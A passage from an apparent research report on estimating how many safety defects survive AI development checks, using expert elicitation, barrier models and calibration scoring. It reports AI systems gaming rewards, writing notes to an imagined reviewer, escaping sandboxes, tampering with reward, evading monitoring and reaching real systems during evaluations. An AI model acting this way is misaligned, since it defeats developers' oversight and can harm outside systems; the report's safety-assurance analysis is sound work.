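The experts' factors clearly improved predictions of how many defects were present, although the prediction for one release was still off by 132% and nobody at T-Mobile could explain why. The experts' predictions of the share of defects that the tests found were hardly better than the median of past releases, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Only two of their five factors for the tests were useful. Kläs and colleagues think this was because the testing process hardly changed between releases. The quality of the test cases probably mattered most, but the department had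 few ways to judge it.

A 10% relative error in a predicted detection rate can cause a much larger error in the predicted number of missed defects. If tests find 90% of defects and the prediction is 81%, the predicted share missed is 19% when the true share is 10%. If tests find only half of the defects, the same relative error changes the predicted share missed from 50% to 55%. Estimates of detection therefore need to be most accurate for the best checks. T-Mobile kept its actual detection rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which case applied.

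The experts also found it very hard to separate a factor's effect on the number of defects from its effect on the tests. Two of the factors they listed affected both. Unclear requirements, for instance, can cause developers to make mistakes and leave testers unsure what to look for. Kläs and colleagues advise against using any factor for both.

They also suggest that the method needs at least five past releases. When they simulated its use over time, the error was about 125% with four releases, 40% with five, and mostly lower after that. But the prediction from four releases was for the release that nobody could explain, and the model's error for that release was just as large when it was fitted to seven others. The T-Mobile data therefore give little support for five as a minimum.

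### Software for nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators need to know how likely a plant's protection software is to fail when it has to act, but such failures are too rare to estimate this by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore sponsored a model that starts from how developers produced the software. The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) describes how Brookhaven National Laboratory and its partners built the model with three rounds of expert elicitation.

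A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from causes to effects. Each quantity has a table with the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of its causes. The nuclear model covers five phases of development, from requirements to installation. In each phase, the quality of the development work affects how many defects developers insert, and the quality of the checks affects how many they detect. The size and complexity of the software matter too. The model uses separate detection probabilities for defects from the current phase and defects left over from earlier phases. It converts the number of defects remaining after the last phase into a probability of failure.

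In the first round, experts in software quality decided which quantities the network should include and which arrows should connect them. In the second, experts estimated the numbers for the tables, and the analysts fitted probability distributions to their answers. These two rounds produced a general model of nuclear safety software. In the third round, people who knew how two systems had been developed judged how well the developers and checkers had done their work, and the model turned those judgements into predictions. One system was for controlling a test reactor in Idaho, and the other was a prototype protection system from South Korea.

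Between the second and third rounds, the analysts updated the tables with published figures and a small amount of project data. Sparse data can correct an expert's estimate, as an invented example shows. The experts expect a medium-quality check to find 60% of defects, and the analysts give this opinion the same weight as ten observed defects, six of which were found. If records then show that such a check found three of ten defects, the new estimate is (6 + 3) / (10 + 10), or 45%. With 100 observed defects and the same success rate, the experts' opinion would have little effect, and the estimate would fall to about 33%.

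The NRC cautioned that, because data were limited, the results do not necessarily represent the real quality and safety of the two systems. The trial showed that analysts could build and run such a model, but it could not show that the predictions were right. The report recommends training the model on real development and operating data. It also notes that after more than two decades of work on networks of this kind, researchers still disagreed about which features of development to include and how strongly they affect the number of defects.

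Counting can replace some of the judgement. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Removal* describes a method that rates defect removal partly by the average number of reviews per task. Anyone with access to the records can check this number. However, it does not measure how good the reviewers are, so two careless reviews could score higher than one thorough review.

### Judging whether a fix will work

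Engineers who operate underwater robots have asked experts how likely a planned remedy is to remove a fault that has already appeared. Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments*, followed up on such estimates for the Explorer, a vehicle that travels alone under Arctic ice. Losing one is expensive, and the crew cannot contact it during a mission to fix a problem.

Trials of the vehicle in safe waters had revealed 54 faults. At a workshop in Canada in January 2010, five experienced builders and users of the vehicle estimated how likely each fault was to cause its loss. For each fault, they also agreed on a single probability that the planned remedy would remove it. The risk model multiplies the chance of loss by the chance that the remedy fails, so a 10% risk with a remedy that is 90% likely to work becomes 1%. For one mission of 336 km, the remedies reduced the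 estimated chance of loss by 24%. Brito and Dawson say such a reduction can determine whether a mission goes ahead.

In 2011, a panel with four of the same experts recorded what had happened to the remedies. For each, they noted whether the team had carried it out and tested it, and how much effort it had taken. Brito and Dawson compared these answers with the faults that came back during 20 later missions by two identical vehicles. Grouping the 45 entries in their published data by the experts' original estimates gives this result:

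| Estimated chance that the remedy would work | Faults | Faults that came back |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 30 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 |
| Below 50% | 5 | 2 |

The experts were good at telling the more reliable remedies from the less reliable ones, but it is harder to say whether their probabilities were right. Together, the probabilities implied that about 13 of the remedies would fail, but only five faults recurred. This could mean the experts were too pessimistic, yet Brito and Dawson concluded that the experts tended to underestimate the risks. We can't tell from the data which view is right, because luck alone can keep a fault from recurring. The team had taken no action against two of the faults that never recurred.

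The team had also taken no action against three of the five faults that did recur. In those cases, the experts may have been right about the remedy and wrong to assume that somebody would apply it. This fits Brito and Dawson's statistical model, in which a fault was less likely to return if the experts had rated the remedy highly, and also if the team had put more effort into it. All five recurring faults had received little effort, and 30 of the other 40 had received more than any of them. Brito and Dawson suspect that the experts gave too little weight to effort, much as people underestimate how long their own projects will take. They suggest dividing a remedy into smaller tasks and asking experts about each.

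This study cannot show whether experts can judge the joint effect of several measures, such as a review followed by a test, which an AI developer would also want to know. Brito and Dawson wanted to examine how experts weigh individual measures when they judge the overall effect, but the panel had agreed on only one probability for each fault, whatever the remedy involved. A NASA method they describe combines experts' separate estimates for each measure and allows for the possibility that one measure introduces a new fault. To find out which approach is more accurate, researchers would need both kinds of estimate for the same faults and a record of which faults remained.

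### Using these methods for AI

An AI developer can copy the procedures from these studies but should not reuse the numbers. COQUALMO's removal fractions are for defects in conventional programs, and Kläs and colleagues expected different results even from another organisation that checked the same kind of software.

The hybrid method seems the easiest to adopt because it needs only a few past projects and little of the experts' time. A developer could divide the number of faults that reviewers found in earlier releases' training environments by the number of environments. Experts would then judge how the next release differs, for example because the tasks are new or the reviewers have less time. GPT-4o's five major updates would give OpenAI as many data points as the spacecraft study had, but they would be useful only if the company had developed and checked them in a similar way.

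A prediction of this kind can serve as a warning during development. If a developer expects a review to find 36 faults and it finds 10, either the environments have unusually few faults or the review missed many of them. Staff would have to investigate before treating the low number as good news.

Estimates of how many defects a check misses have much weaker support. Of these studies, only the one at T-Mobile compared predictions of a check's effectiveness with data on missed defects, and the experts' predictions were little better than the median of past releases. An AI developer could repeat the comparison by recording, for every defect found late, which earlier checks had a chance to catch it. If its experts don't predict detection better than its own past average does, it should use the average.

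Even that average may be too high because it leaves out the defects that nobody finds, as did the detection rates that Bloomfield and Guerra first calculated. Users can notice many faults in a telecommunications service, but a language model with a hidden unsafe behaviour may work normally for almost everyone.

The underwater missions suggest another precaution, which takes almost no effort. When developers ask experts how likely an audit is to find a defect, they should specify whether to account for the chance that staff will shorten or skip the audit. Otherwise, an expert may give a good estimate for a full audit that never happens.

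## Turning AI development into questions experts can answer

An expert asked about "the audit" has to guess which audit, how long the auditors have and what counts as success. Experts will guess differently, so they may give different answers even if they hold the same opinions. To write precise questions, a developer first needs to map how it actually builds its models, including where defects can enter and which checks follow.

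### Mapping the process

Bloomfield and Guerra's first project showed that the map has to follow actual practice rather than the written plan. Practice can also change within months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. An automated system reviewed all training environments before and during training, and a person decided what to do about each one it flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review. An expert describing the check in June would therefore have described a different process from the one in place in March.

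The map also has to show where work returns to an earlier stage. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its rewards. For instance, it was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Staff changed the environments and resumed training from a saved copy of the model. A simple diagram in which training follows review would omit these changes, which came after the first review and could have introduced new faults.

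The map should also include outside suppliers. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations because a third party had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic already monitored its agents' internal work, but it admits that this monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. These incidents happened during testing, so a count of defects remaining at public release would not include them. A developer could therefore also estimate the remaining defects at earlier points, such as OpenAI's safety review before internal use.

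Companies that build products on other developers' models need a map that starts before they begin coding. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who do this work, asking about each stage in turn, and surveyed 86 more. Most were well aware of safety concerns but often did too little about them while preparing a project and choosing a model. The map should therefore include stages that have no safety checks, because listing only existing checks would hide these gaps.

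The table below lists some kinds of defect for five stages of developing a large model. Many of the entries come from Anthropic's account. Others come from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposal's checks, such as having both AI agents and people clean the training data. The proposal covers only RL, and the entries for pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, are illustrations.

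| Stage | Possible defects | Checks that could catch them |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data that causes a hidden unsafe behaviour | Cleaning by AI agents; manual review |
| Pre-training | Harmful documents that a faulty filter let through | Comparison of the loaded data with the plan; tests on saved copies of the model |
| RL environments | Grading that rewards cheating; tasks with no honest solution | Automated review; human decisions on flagged environments; a second review after repairs |
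| Evaluations | An unintended route to the internet; an AI grader that disagrees with human experts | Verification of the settings before each evaluation; supervised attempts by the model to escape; comparison with experts' grades |
| Deployment configuration | An internal agent that runs with weaker safeguards than intended | Automated review of changes to infrastructure code |

Defects in evaluations need special care because they weaken a check. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports examples from Anthropic's advice on testing. Results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice, and a test with single prompts can miss a model that gives harmful answers only by the fifth message. Faults like these lower the audit's detection probability. If experts' estimates of that probability already account for them, the developer should not count them again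 as residual defects. But a route to the internet can cause harm during the test itself, so it needs its own introduction rate.

### Finding out which defects occur

A developer can draw up its list of defects by interviewing the people who do the work. *A Field Study on the Elicitation and Classification of Defects* (Holling, Méndez Fernández and Pretschner, 2016) tested a procedure for this in 43 interviews at four companies or departments that made conventional software. Each participant spent half an hour preparing answers to seven questions and another half hour being interviewed. The questions included what frequently goes wrong, which faults are hardest to spot and which mistakes newcomers make. People are reluctant to admit problems in their own projects, so the interviewer promised anonymity and avoided sitting directly opposite them, because that can feel like an interrogation.

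The interviews revealed both technical defects, which are in the product, and process-related defects, which are in how people work. Many participants said that process-related defects caused technical ones. For example, incomplete specifications led to wrong initial values in car software. Only technical defects should have their own introduction rates in a barrier model, because counting both an incomplete specification and the errors it caused would count the same problem twice. The causes are still worth recording, because they show which of the model's inputs are likely to rise and fall together.

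The number of people who mention a defect does not measure how often it occurs. At a supplier of mostly automotive software, 12 of 24 participants named the most frequently mentioned fault. This suggests that the fault is widespread, but they could all have been thinking of one memorable case. Estimating how often a defect is introduced therefore requires a separate question.

Holling and colleagues stopped when further interviews produced no new defects. All four partners already knew most or all of the defects on their lists, although the automotive supplier said it now better understood how often they occurred. The procedure therefore seems good at gathering what an organisation's staff collectively know, which a panel of experts needs before it makes estimates.

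### Choosing the wording

An introduction rate requires a unit of exposure, such as a release, a training run or an environment, and the choice of unit can change the count. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the cybersecurity publication SC Media, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. That is about one case per 47,000 runs, but the three cases may not be three separate defects. Irregular, a company that runs such evaluations, said that its customers' public disclosures all traced back to the same issue in one test scenario. A developer that counted each incident as a defect would overestimate how often defects enter and underestimate how much damage one defect can do.

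For faulty grading, the environment is a convenient unit, because the number of environments changes between releases. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The rate at which faulty environments are introduced could be higher or lower than 10%, because earlier checks had already removed some, the new checks missed others, and some flags may have been false alarms. The rate also depends on what counts as a fault. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) claim that two thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 models had leaks in their Git logs, which record changes to code. They plan to audit such environments but do not explain how anyone counted the leaks, so their figure deserves less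 weight than Anthropic's. Even if both figures are right, they describe different faults.

Experts also need to know how serious a defect must be to count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk from California and the European Union. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. This threshold is unsuitable for sorting faults in training environments, because an expert would have to imagine everything that might happen between the training run and a disaster to decide whether a grading fault qualified. It is easier to ask about faults serious enough that an experienced engineer who knew of them would withdraw the environment. The developer can then ask separately how likely such a fault is to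 contribute to a catastrophe.

A detection probability applies to one version of a check, carried out with a stated amount of effort. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can range from an afternoon's work to a large project. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o before its launch and had access to several versions of the model over several months.

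Monitoring at OpenAI shows how quickly a safety check can change while keeping the same name. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used to focus monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. By 18 August, it required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For its newer model Astra, it had extended the requirement to all use with tools. Even an accurate estimate from July for "the monitoring system" would therefore be out of date by September.

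The next choice is whether a fault must be fixed to count as caught. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor flags 80 of 100 faulty environments, reviewers accept 60 of those warnings, and engineers repair 54 of the environments. The monitor's detection rate is 80%, but the barrier model should use 54%, because 46 faults remain. The rules for handling a warning can affect this number as much as the monitor does. At OpenAI, staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to prove it false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This should cause fewer wrong dismissals than a rule that lets work continue until someone proves a fault.

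When a check finds a defect during training, the repair may also have to undo what the model has already learned. Correcting an environment prevents further damage but does not remove a habit the model picked up there. This is why Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of Mythos Preview in February.

Repairs can introduce new defects, a possibility that the basic formula leaves out. If R defects reach a check that removes a share D of them, and each repair introduces q new defects on average, the number left is:

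R × (1 − D) + R × D × q

In the running example, the review repairs 12 of the 20 grading faults and leaves 8. If one repair in ten introduces a new fault, the repairs add 1.2 faults, so 9.2 go forward to training. After the April freeze, Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before entering another training run. In a barrier model, this certification is an additional check on the 1.2 new faults, and it may also catch some old faults that engineers mistakenly thought they had fixed.

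### Six questions for the running example

The question "How effective is red-teaming?" doesn't specify the kind of defect, the amount of effort or the meaning of "effective". A better version is "Of 100 defects of this kind that reached this check, how many would it find and lead to a fix?" The words "that reached this check" limit the question to defects that earlier checks missed. The question uses 100 defects so that experts picture a group of cases instead of an abstract probability.

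The questions below use this wording for the developer with two kinds of defect and three checks. The amounts of work and effort are invented.

| Quantity | Question |
|---|---|
| Introduction of faulty grading | Engineers will submit 200 environments for the next release. How many will have grading that rewards something other than the intended task, so badly that an experienced engineer who knew of it would withdraw the environment? |
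| Review for faulty grading | Of 100 such environments that reach the current review (an automated scan and one hour of a reviewer's time), how many will staff successfully repair or withdraw before training as a result? |
| Test for faulty grading | Of 100 such environments that the review missed, how many will the current tests during training find, and lead staff to remove along with their effects on the model? |
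| Introduction of data causing hidden behaviour | The next release will use 50 new datasets. How many will contain data that would cause a hidden behaviour on the attached list if nobody removed it? |
| Audit for hidden behaviour | Of 100 finished models with such a behaviour that the review and the test missed, in how many will three auditors with ten working days find it, and staff remove it before release? |
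| New faults from repairs | Of 100 environments that engineers repair after the review, how many will have a new grading fault of the same severity? |

The first five questions supply five of the eight inputs in the running example, and the other three inputs come from asking the same questions about a different defect or check. The sixth question supplies q. Experts should assume that the auditors get their full ten days, and the organisers can estimate separately how often staff shorten the audit.

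### How far to divide a question

The question about the review could be split into three: how many faults the review flags, how many of those flags staff accept, and how many repairs succeed. Each is easier to picture than the original question. Different people may also know the answers, since an engineer who built the scanner may not know how reviewers treat its warnings. If the result is poor, the developer can see whether to improve the scanner or the reviewers' instructions.

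However, the number of questions grows quickly. In the earlier example of five kinds of defect and three checks, dividing each detection probability into three steps raises the number of inputs from 20 to 50, which would take an expert more than four hours at five minutes each. The number of pairs of inputs that might rise and fall together grows even faster, from 190 to 1,225. Analysts won't ask experts about all of these pairs, so they will assume that most are unrelated, often without evidence.

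Errors in the estimates for each step can multiply, as they can in COQUALMO, so it is worth also asking some experts to estimate the total directly. If their three answers imply that staff repair 54 of every 100 faults, but their direct estimate is 80, they have probably forgotten a step in one of the two answers and should discuss the difference before revising either.

It seems sensible to split a question only where the parts have different evidence or different remedies. Warnings and dismissals are worth separating if the monitoring software logs them, because staff can re-examine a sample of the dismissed warnings and use a count instead of an opinion. There is less reason to ask separately about ten kinds of faulty grading if the same reviewers look for all of them in the same way and no records distinguish them.

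### Is unsafe behaviour countable?

A sceptic might accept these questions for faulty environments but object that nobody can count unsafe behaviour in a trained model. Unlike a programming error, which is usually in a particular place and can be removed by correcting the code, a tendency to flatter users has no specific location. It comes in degrees, may appear only in some situations, and can have several causes acting together, as it apparently did in GPT-4o.

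An experiment at Anthropic illustrates the extent to which defects can be counted. Staff deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier training or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system it was supposed to stay in) and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and evade monitoring to cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

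The faulty environments are easy to count, and the comparison is good evidence that they caused much of the misbehaviour. But there is no correct count of the defects in the finished model. Each harmful behaviour could count as a defect, or there could be one defect, a strong tendency to seek high scores, that explains them all. The experiment also doesn't show how the harm depends on the number of faulty environments, so a developer that expects two or three to remain cannot infer how its model will behave. Anthropic does not think that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

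A developer can avoid part of this problem by counting defects in data and environments, but asking a yes-or-no question about the finished model. Experts then estimate the probability that a release has a defined behaviour. Developers already make such claims in words rather than as probabilities. One heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reads "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible".

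This form fits the barrier model well. Suppose the probabilities that five behaviours remain in a release are 10%, 5%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The expected number that remain is the sum of these probabilities, 0.23, even if the behaviours tend to occur together. The chance that at least one remains is therefore at most 23%, and it is at least 10%, the probability of the most likely one.

The difficulty is defining "present". Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Propensity is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose how often a behaviour must occur to count as present, and in which situations to measure it. Suppose the threshold is one run in 1,000. A behaviour that occurs that often has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 independent test runs. But a behaviour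 that occurred once in 47,000 runs, like the incidents in Anthropic's review, would count as absent, and the same test would miss it about 94% of the time. It could still cause serious harm if the model carried out millions of tasks.

The choice of situations can matter even more. Models could reach real systems only where a test environment was open to the internet, so averaging over all 141,000 runs hides how they behave when they can. A useful definition might be "attacks a real system outside the permitted scope in at least one run in 100, when the task has no permitted solution and the internet is accessible". Experts can agree on what this means even if they give different estimates of its probability.

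The definition of a "present" defect should describe what the model would do in use, whether or not the auditors see it. It must not refer to the check that experts are judging. If "present" meant "visible in the audit", the audit would find every defect by definition.

The yes-or-no question answers the objection well for behaviours that are specific enough to define in this way. It removes the need to decide how many defects a model has, though it requires some arbitrary thresholds. It is less helpful for something like a gradual loss of honesty across many kinds of task, where any threshold would leave out most of what matters. An estimate of how often the behaviour occurs would be more informative there, but it would not be a count of defects or a probability that one is present.

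### Defects that nobody has listed

Both forms of question cover only what someone has thought to ask about. Anthropic's incidents show that a list can be incomplete even if it contains every relevant kind of defect. The company attributed the incidents mainly to motivated reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing their environment was simulated, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. It had described both in earlier reports on its models, but admitted in a later assessment that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

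These behaviours had combined with faults in the evaluations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access when they did, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Experts could have accurately answered separate questions about the models and the test environments without anyone estimating the chance of this combination. Anthropic has since added tests of such situations, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope. These tests fill the gap the incidents revealed, but other combinations may still be untested.

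More interviews will not necessarily help. Gao and colleagues found no new themes after their 13th interview, but this shows only that similar people had little to add. They therefore also compared the developers' concerns with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events. A developer can do the same with its own list, using incidents both at the company and elsewhere. This will reveal kinds of defect that its staff have overlooked, but not any that have not yet caused a recorded incident.

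A question about "all other defects" would give experts no particular case to imagine and no checks to assess. A dated list of defect kinds is a better starting point. Each time staff discover a defect after release, they record whether its kind was on the list when the release went out. Suppose 6 of the last 30 such defects were of unlisted kinds. If unlisted kinds make up the same share of all residual defects, the total in the running example rises from about 3.0 to 3.7 per release. The true number is probably higher, because staff are less likely to discover defects they aren't looking for.

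## Choosing experts and measuring their calibration

The engineers who run a check usually know the most about it, but they have a reason to overestimate how many defects it finds because they are judging their own work. Outsiders have less reason to overestimate, but they also know less about the check. A developer can't tell from job titles who will give better estimates, so it also needs to test how well each candidate's stated uncertainty matches what happens.

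### Four groups of candidates

| Candidates | What they know best | What they may not know | What could bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who build the model or run its checks | How staff really carry out the checks, including the shortcuts | How often similar checks fail elsewhere | Pride in their work, pressure to release on time, fear of blame |
| Outside auditors | Failures at several developers | Steps that the developer doesn't show them | Hope of another contract, an interest in making audits look effective |
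| Safety engineers from other industries | How checks fail over many years of use | How models acquire unsafe behaviour | Attachment to their own industry's methods and figures |
| Generalist forecasters | How to express uncertainty as probabilities | Nearly everything about the developer's process | No direct stake, but no penalty for a poor answer that nobody can check |

The last column follows from each group's position. It doesn't show how much these incentives distort estimates in practice.

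El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, tested whether engineers can judge their own inspections. At Bosch Telecom in Germany, 30 professional software engineers searched program modules for defects with a one-page checklist, then estimated what percentage they had found. For example, an engineer who has found 15 defects and thinks this is 75% of them implies a total of 20. The researchers had planted defects in the modules, so they could compare the implied totals with the real ones. The median error was zero, and half of the estimates were between 25% too low and 21% too high. The researchers found no sign that experience affected accuracy.

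This is a good result, but as with the T-Mobile predictions, a modest error in the estimated total can badly distort the estimate of how many defects remain. If an engineer finds 12 of 20 defects and underestimates the total by 25%, she will think 3 remain when there are actually 8.

The conditions at Bosch were also fairly easy. The planted defects were ones that staff had found before, so they may have been easier to find than others. The researchers also ignored how serious each defect was. El Emam and colleagues warn that a team under pressure to finish may exaggerate how much it has found. They suggest holding estimators accountable for the quality of the document and the inspection, because a study of cost estimates found that accountability made the estimates more accurate. But an engineer who expects blame for every missed defect could protect herself by claiming that her check finds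 very little. It seems better to hold people accountable for the accuracy of their estimates over many questions.

Outside auditors can face a similar conflict. If a developer asked Irregular how often evaluations are misconfigured, the company would be judging its own product, because its test scenario was behind the incidents its customers disclosed. Safety engineers from other industries depend less on the developer's goodwill, but they may rely too much on familiar figures. In Bloomfield and Guerra's first project, for instance, industry averages would have overstated how many faults the reviews caught.

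Qualifications are a weak predictor of who will estimate well. According to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, researchers in many fields have found no correlation between good judgement under uncertainty and experience, self-ratings or recommendations from colleagues. Selecting people on these grounds can also produce a panel whose members all think alike. Confidence in one's own knowledge may even be a bad sign. In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen cite an earlier finding that software teams were more overconfident when at least one member claimed very high knowledge.

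Knowledge of the subject still helps in some tests. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers' answers to technical questions were better calibrated and more informative than students'. The evidence may be mixed because estimating requires both knowing the subject and expressing uncertainty about it. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* notes that health professionals often know their subject but have no training in expressing uncertainty, and the same is probably true of many engineers.

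A mixed panel seems safest. The engineers can explain to the panel how a check works, and each member can then estimate its detection probability separately. This lets the organisers see whether members with a stake in the check give higher estimates. Experts should disclose conflicts of interest before they start, and the organisers should avoid telling them what estimate would allow the release.

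### Overconfidence, anchoring and availability

Even people with no stake in the answer make systematic errors. One is *overconfidence*, which means giving intervals that are too narrow or probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. In the running example, the review leaves eight grading faults on average. Suppose an engineer knows this average exactly and says she is 90% sure that the next release will have between 6 and 10. Under the Poisson assumption, the number would fall outside that range 38% of the time by chance alone, so a 90% interval would have to run from about 4 to 13.

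Most of the evidence on overconfidence in software concerns hours of work, which are easier to record than missed defects. Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* reports a study of 49 activities in industrial projects. The professionals were "almost certain" that the actual effort would fall within their intervals, but it did only 35% of the time. One participant explained that very wide intervals would suggest "a total lack of competence". An engineer may likewise worry that an honest interval of 20% to 80% for her own check will make her look as if she doesn't understand it.

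*Anchoring* means starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it too little. If the organisers mention that a scan flagged 10% of environments, an expert may put the share of faulty ones at 8% or 12%, even though she knows the scan misses many faults. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* suggests that anchoring may partly explain overconfidence. An expert who starts with a best guess and moves a short way in each direction ends up with a narrow interval. Hiding past figures would remove the anchor but also useful evidence, so it is better to show counts from several releases than from a single one.

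*Availability* means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. After the sycophancy incident, an expert at OpenAI might overestimate the chance of another flattering model and underestimate the chance of a dull technical error, such as the one that exposed Claude's chain of thought in several models without being noticed. But a vivid example doesn't always mislead people. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which code reviewers saw a comment about one bug. The comment didn't make them focus on similar bugs and overlook other kinds, though the researchers had expected it to. It also reminded them of bugs that reviewers don't usually look for. A list of defect types might help a panel in the same way.

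### Scoring probabilities

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a release has a defined behaviour. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square these differences and average them. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that an audit will find a certain defect, which it does, and a 30% chance that it will find another, which it does not. Her score is:

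[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has rescaled the score to make it easier to explain. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes the rescaled version, called the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%.

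An expert gets the best expected Brier score by stating what she believes. If she thinks a defect has a 20% chance of being present and says 20%, her expected score is 0.16. If she says 0% to please her manager, it rises to 0.20.

### Scoring intervals

Most questions in a barrier model ask for a number, so experts answer with an interval. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which he published in 1991, tests such answers on calibration questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how it works. For each question, the expert states a 5% quantile (a value that she thinks the true number has a 5% chance of falling below), a 50% quantile and a 95% quantile. These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true numbers will fall into them. The calibration score measures how surprising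 the observed shares would then be:

Calibration score = P(χ² > 2N × I), where I = Σₖ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of questions, sₖ is the observed share in range k and pₖ is the expected share. I is the relative entropy between the two sets of shares, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they diverge. χ² is a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom, because any three of the four shares determine the last.

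Suppose that, of the true numbers for ten questions, 3, 2, 3 and 2 fall into the four ranges respectively. Then I = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.531. Multiplying this by 20 gives 10.6, and a chi-squared variable exceeds 10.6 with probability of about 0.014. The table compares this result with three others.

| Below the 5% quantile | From 5% to 50% | From 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile | Calibration score |
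|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |

The expert in the top row is overconfident, since half of the true numbers lie outside her 90% intervals. In the bottom row, every interval contains the true number, but the true number is always above the expert's median. Someone who consistently underestimates defects could produce this pattern, and counting how many intervals contain the true number would not reveal it. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a question to fall in each outer range, which is impossible.

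Small differences between high calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane give the example of two experts who state the same 90% intervals for ten questions. One scores 0.83, but the other scores 0.39, even though four of his medians are exactly right, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane therefore treat any score above about 0.05 as good. Of 322 experts in studies from before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

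Ten questions are too few for a precise test. The chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation for so few questions. An overconfident expert can also go undetected by luck. One whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing no more than two questions out of ten.

### Rewarding informative answers

An expert can avoid overconfidence by giving very wide intervals. If she says that a review will find between 5% and 95% of defects, she will probably be right, but she has told the developer almost nothing. The Classical Model therefore adds an *information score*, which measures how far the expert's distribution departs from one that treats every possible value as equally likely. For one question it is:

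Information score = Σₖ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the plausible scale that range k covers. For a percentage, the scale runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, while answers of 30, 50 and 70 score about 0.55, and answers of 5, 50 and 95 score zero. The expert's overall information score is the average over all questions. A wide interval can also score well. According to Hanea and Nane, answers of 15, 17 and 75 score about as well as 40, 50 and 60, because they put nearly half of the probability between 15 and 17.

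Organisers can multiply each expert's calibration score by her information score and use the combined score to weight the experts. If the overconfident expert in the table's top row has an information score of 1.1, her combined score is about 0.015. An expert with a calibration score of 0.55 and an information score of 0.55 gets 0.30, about 20 times as high. Someone who always answers 5, 50 and 95 has an information score of zero, so her combined score is zero however well calibrated she is.

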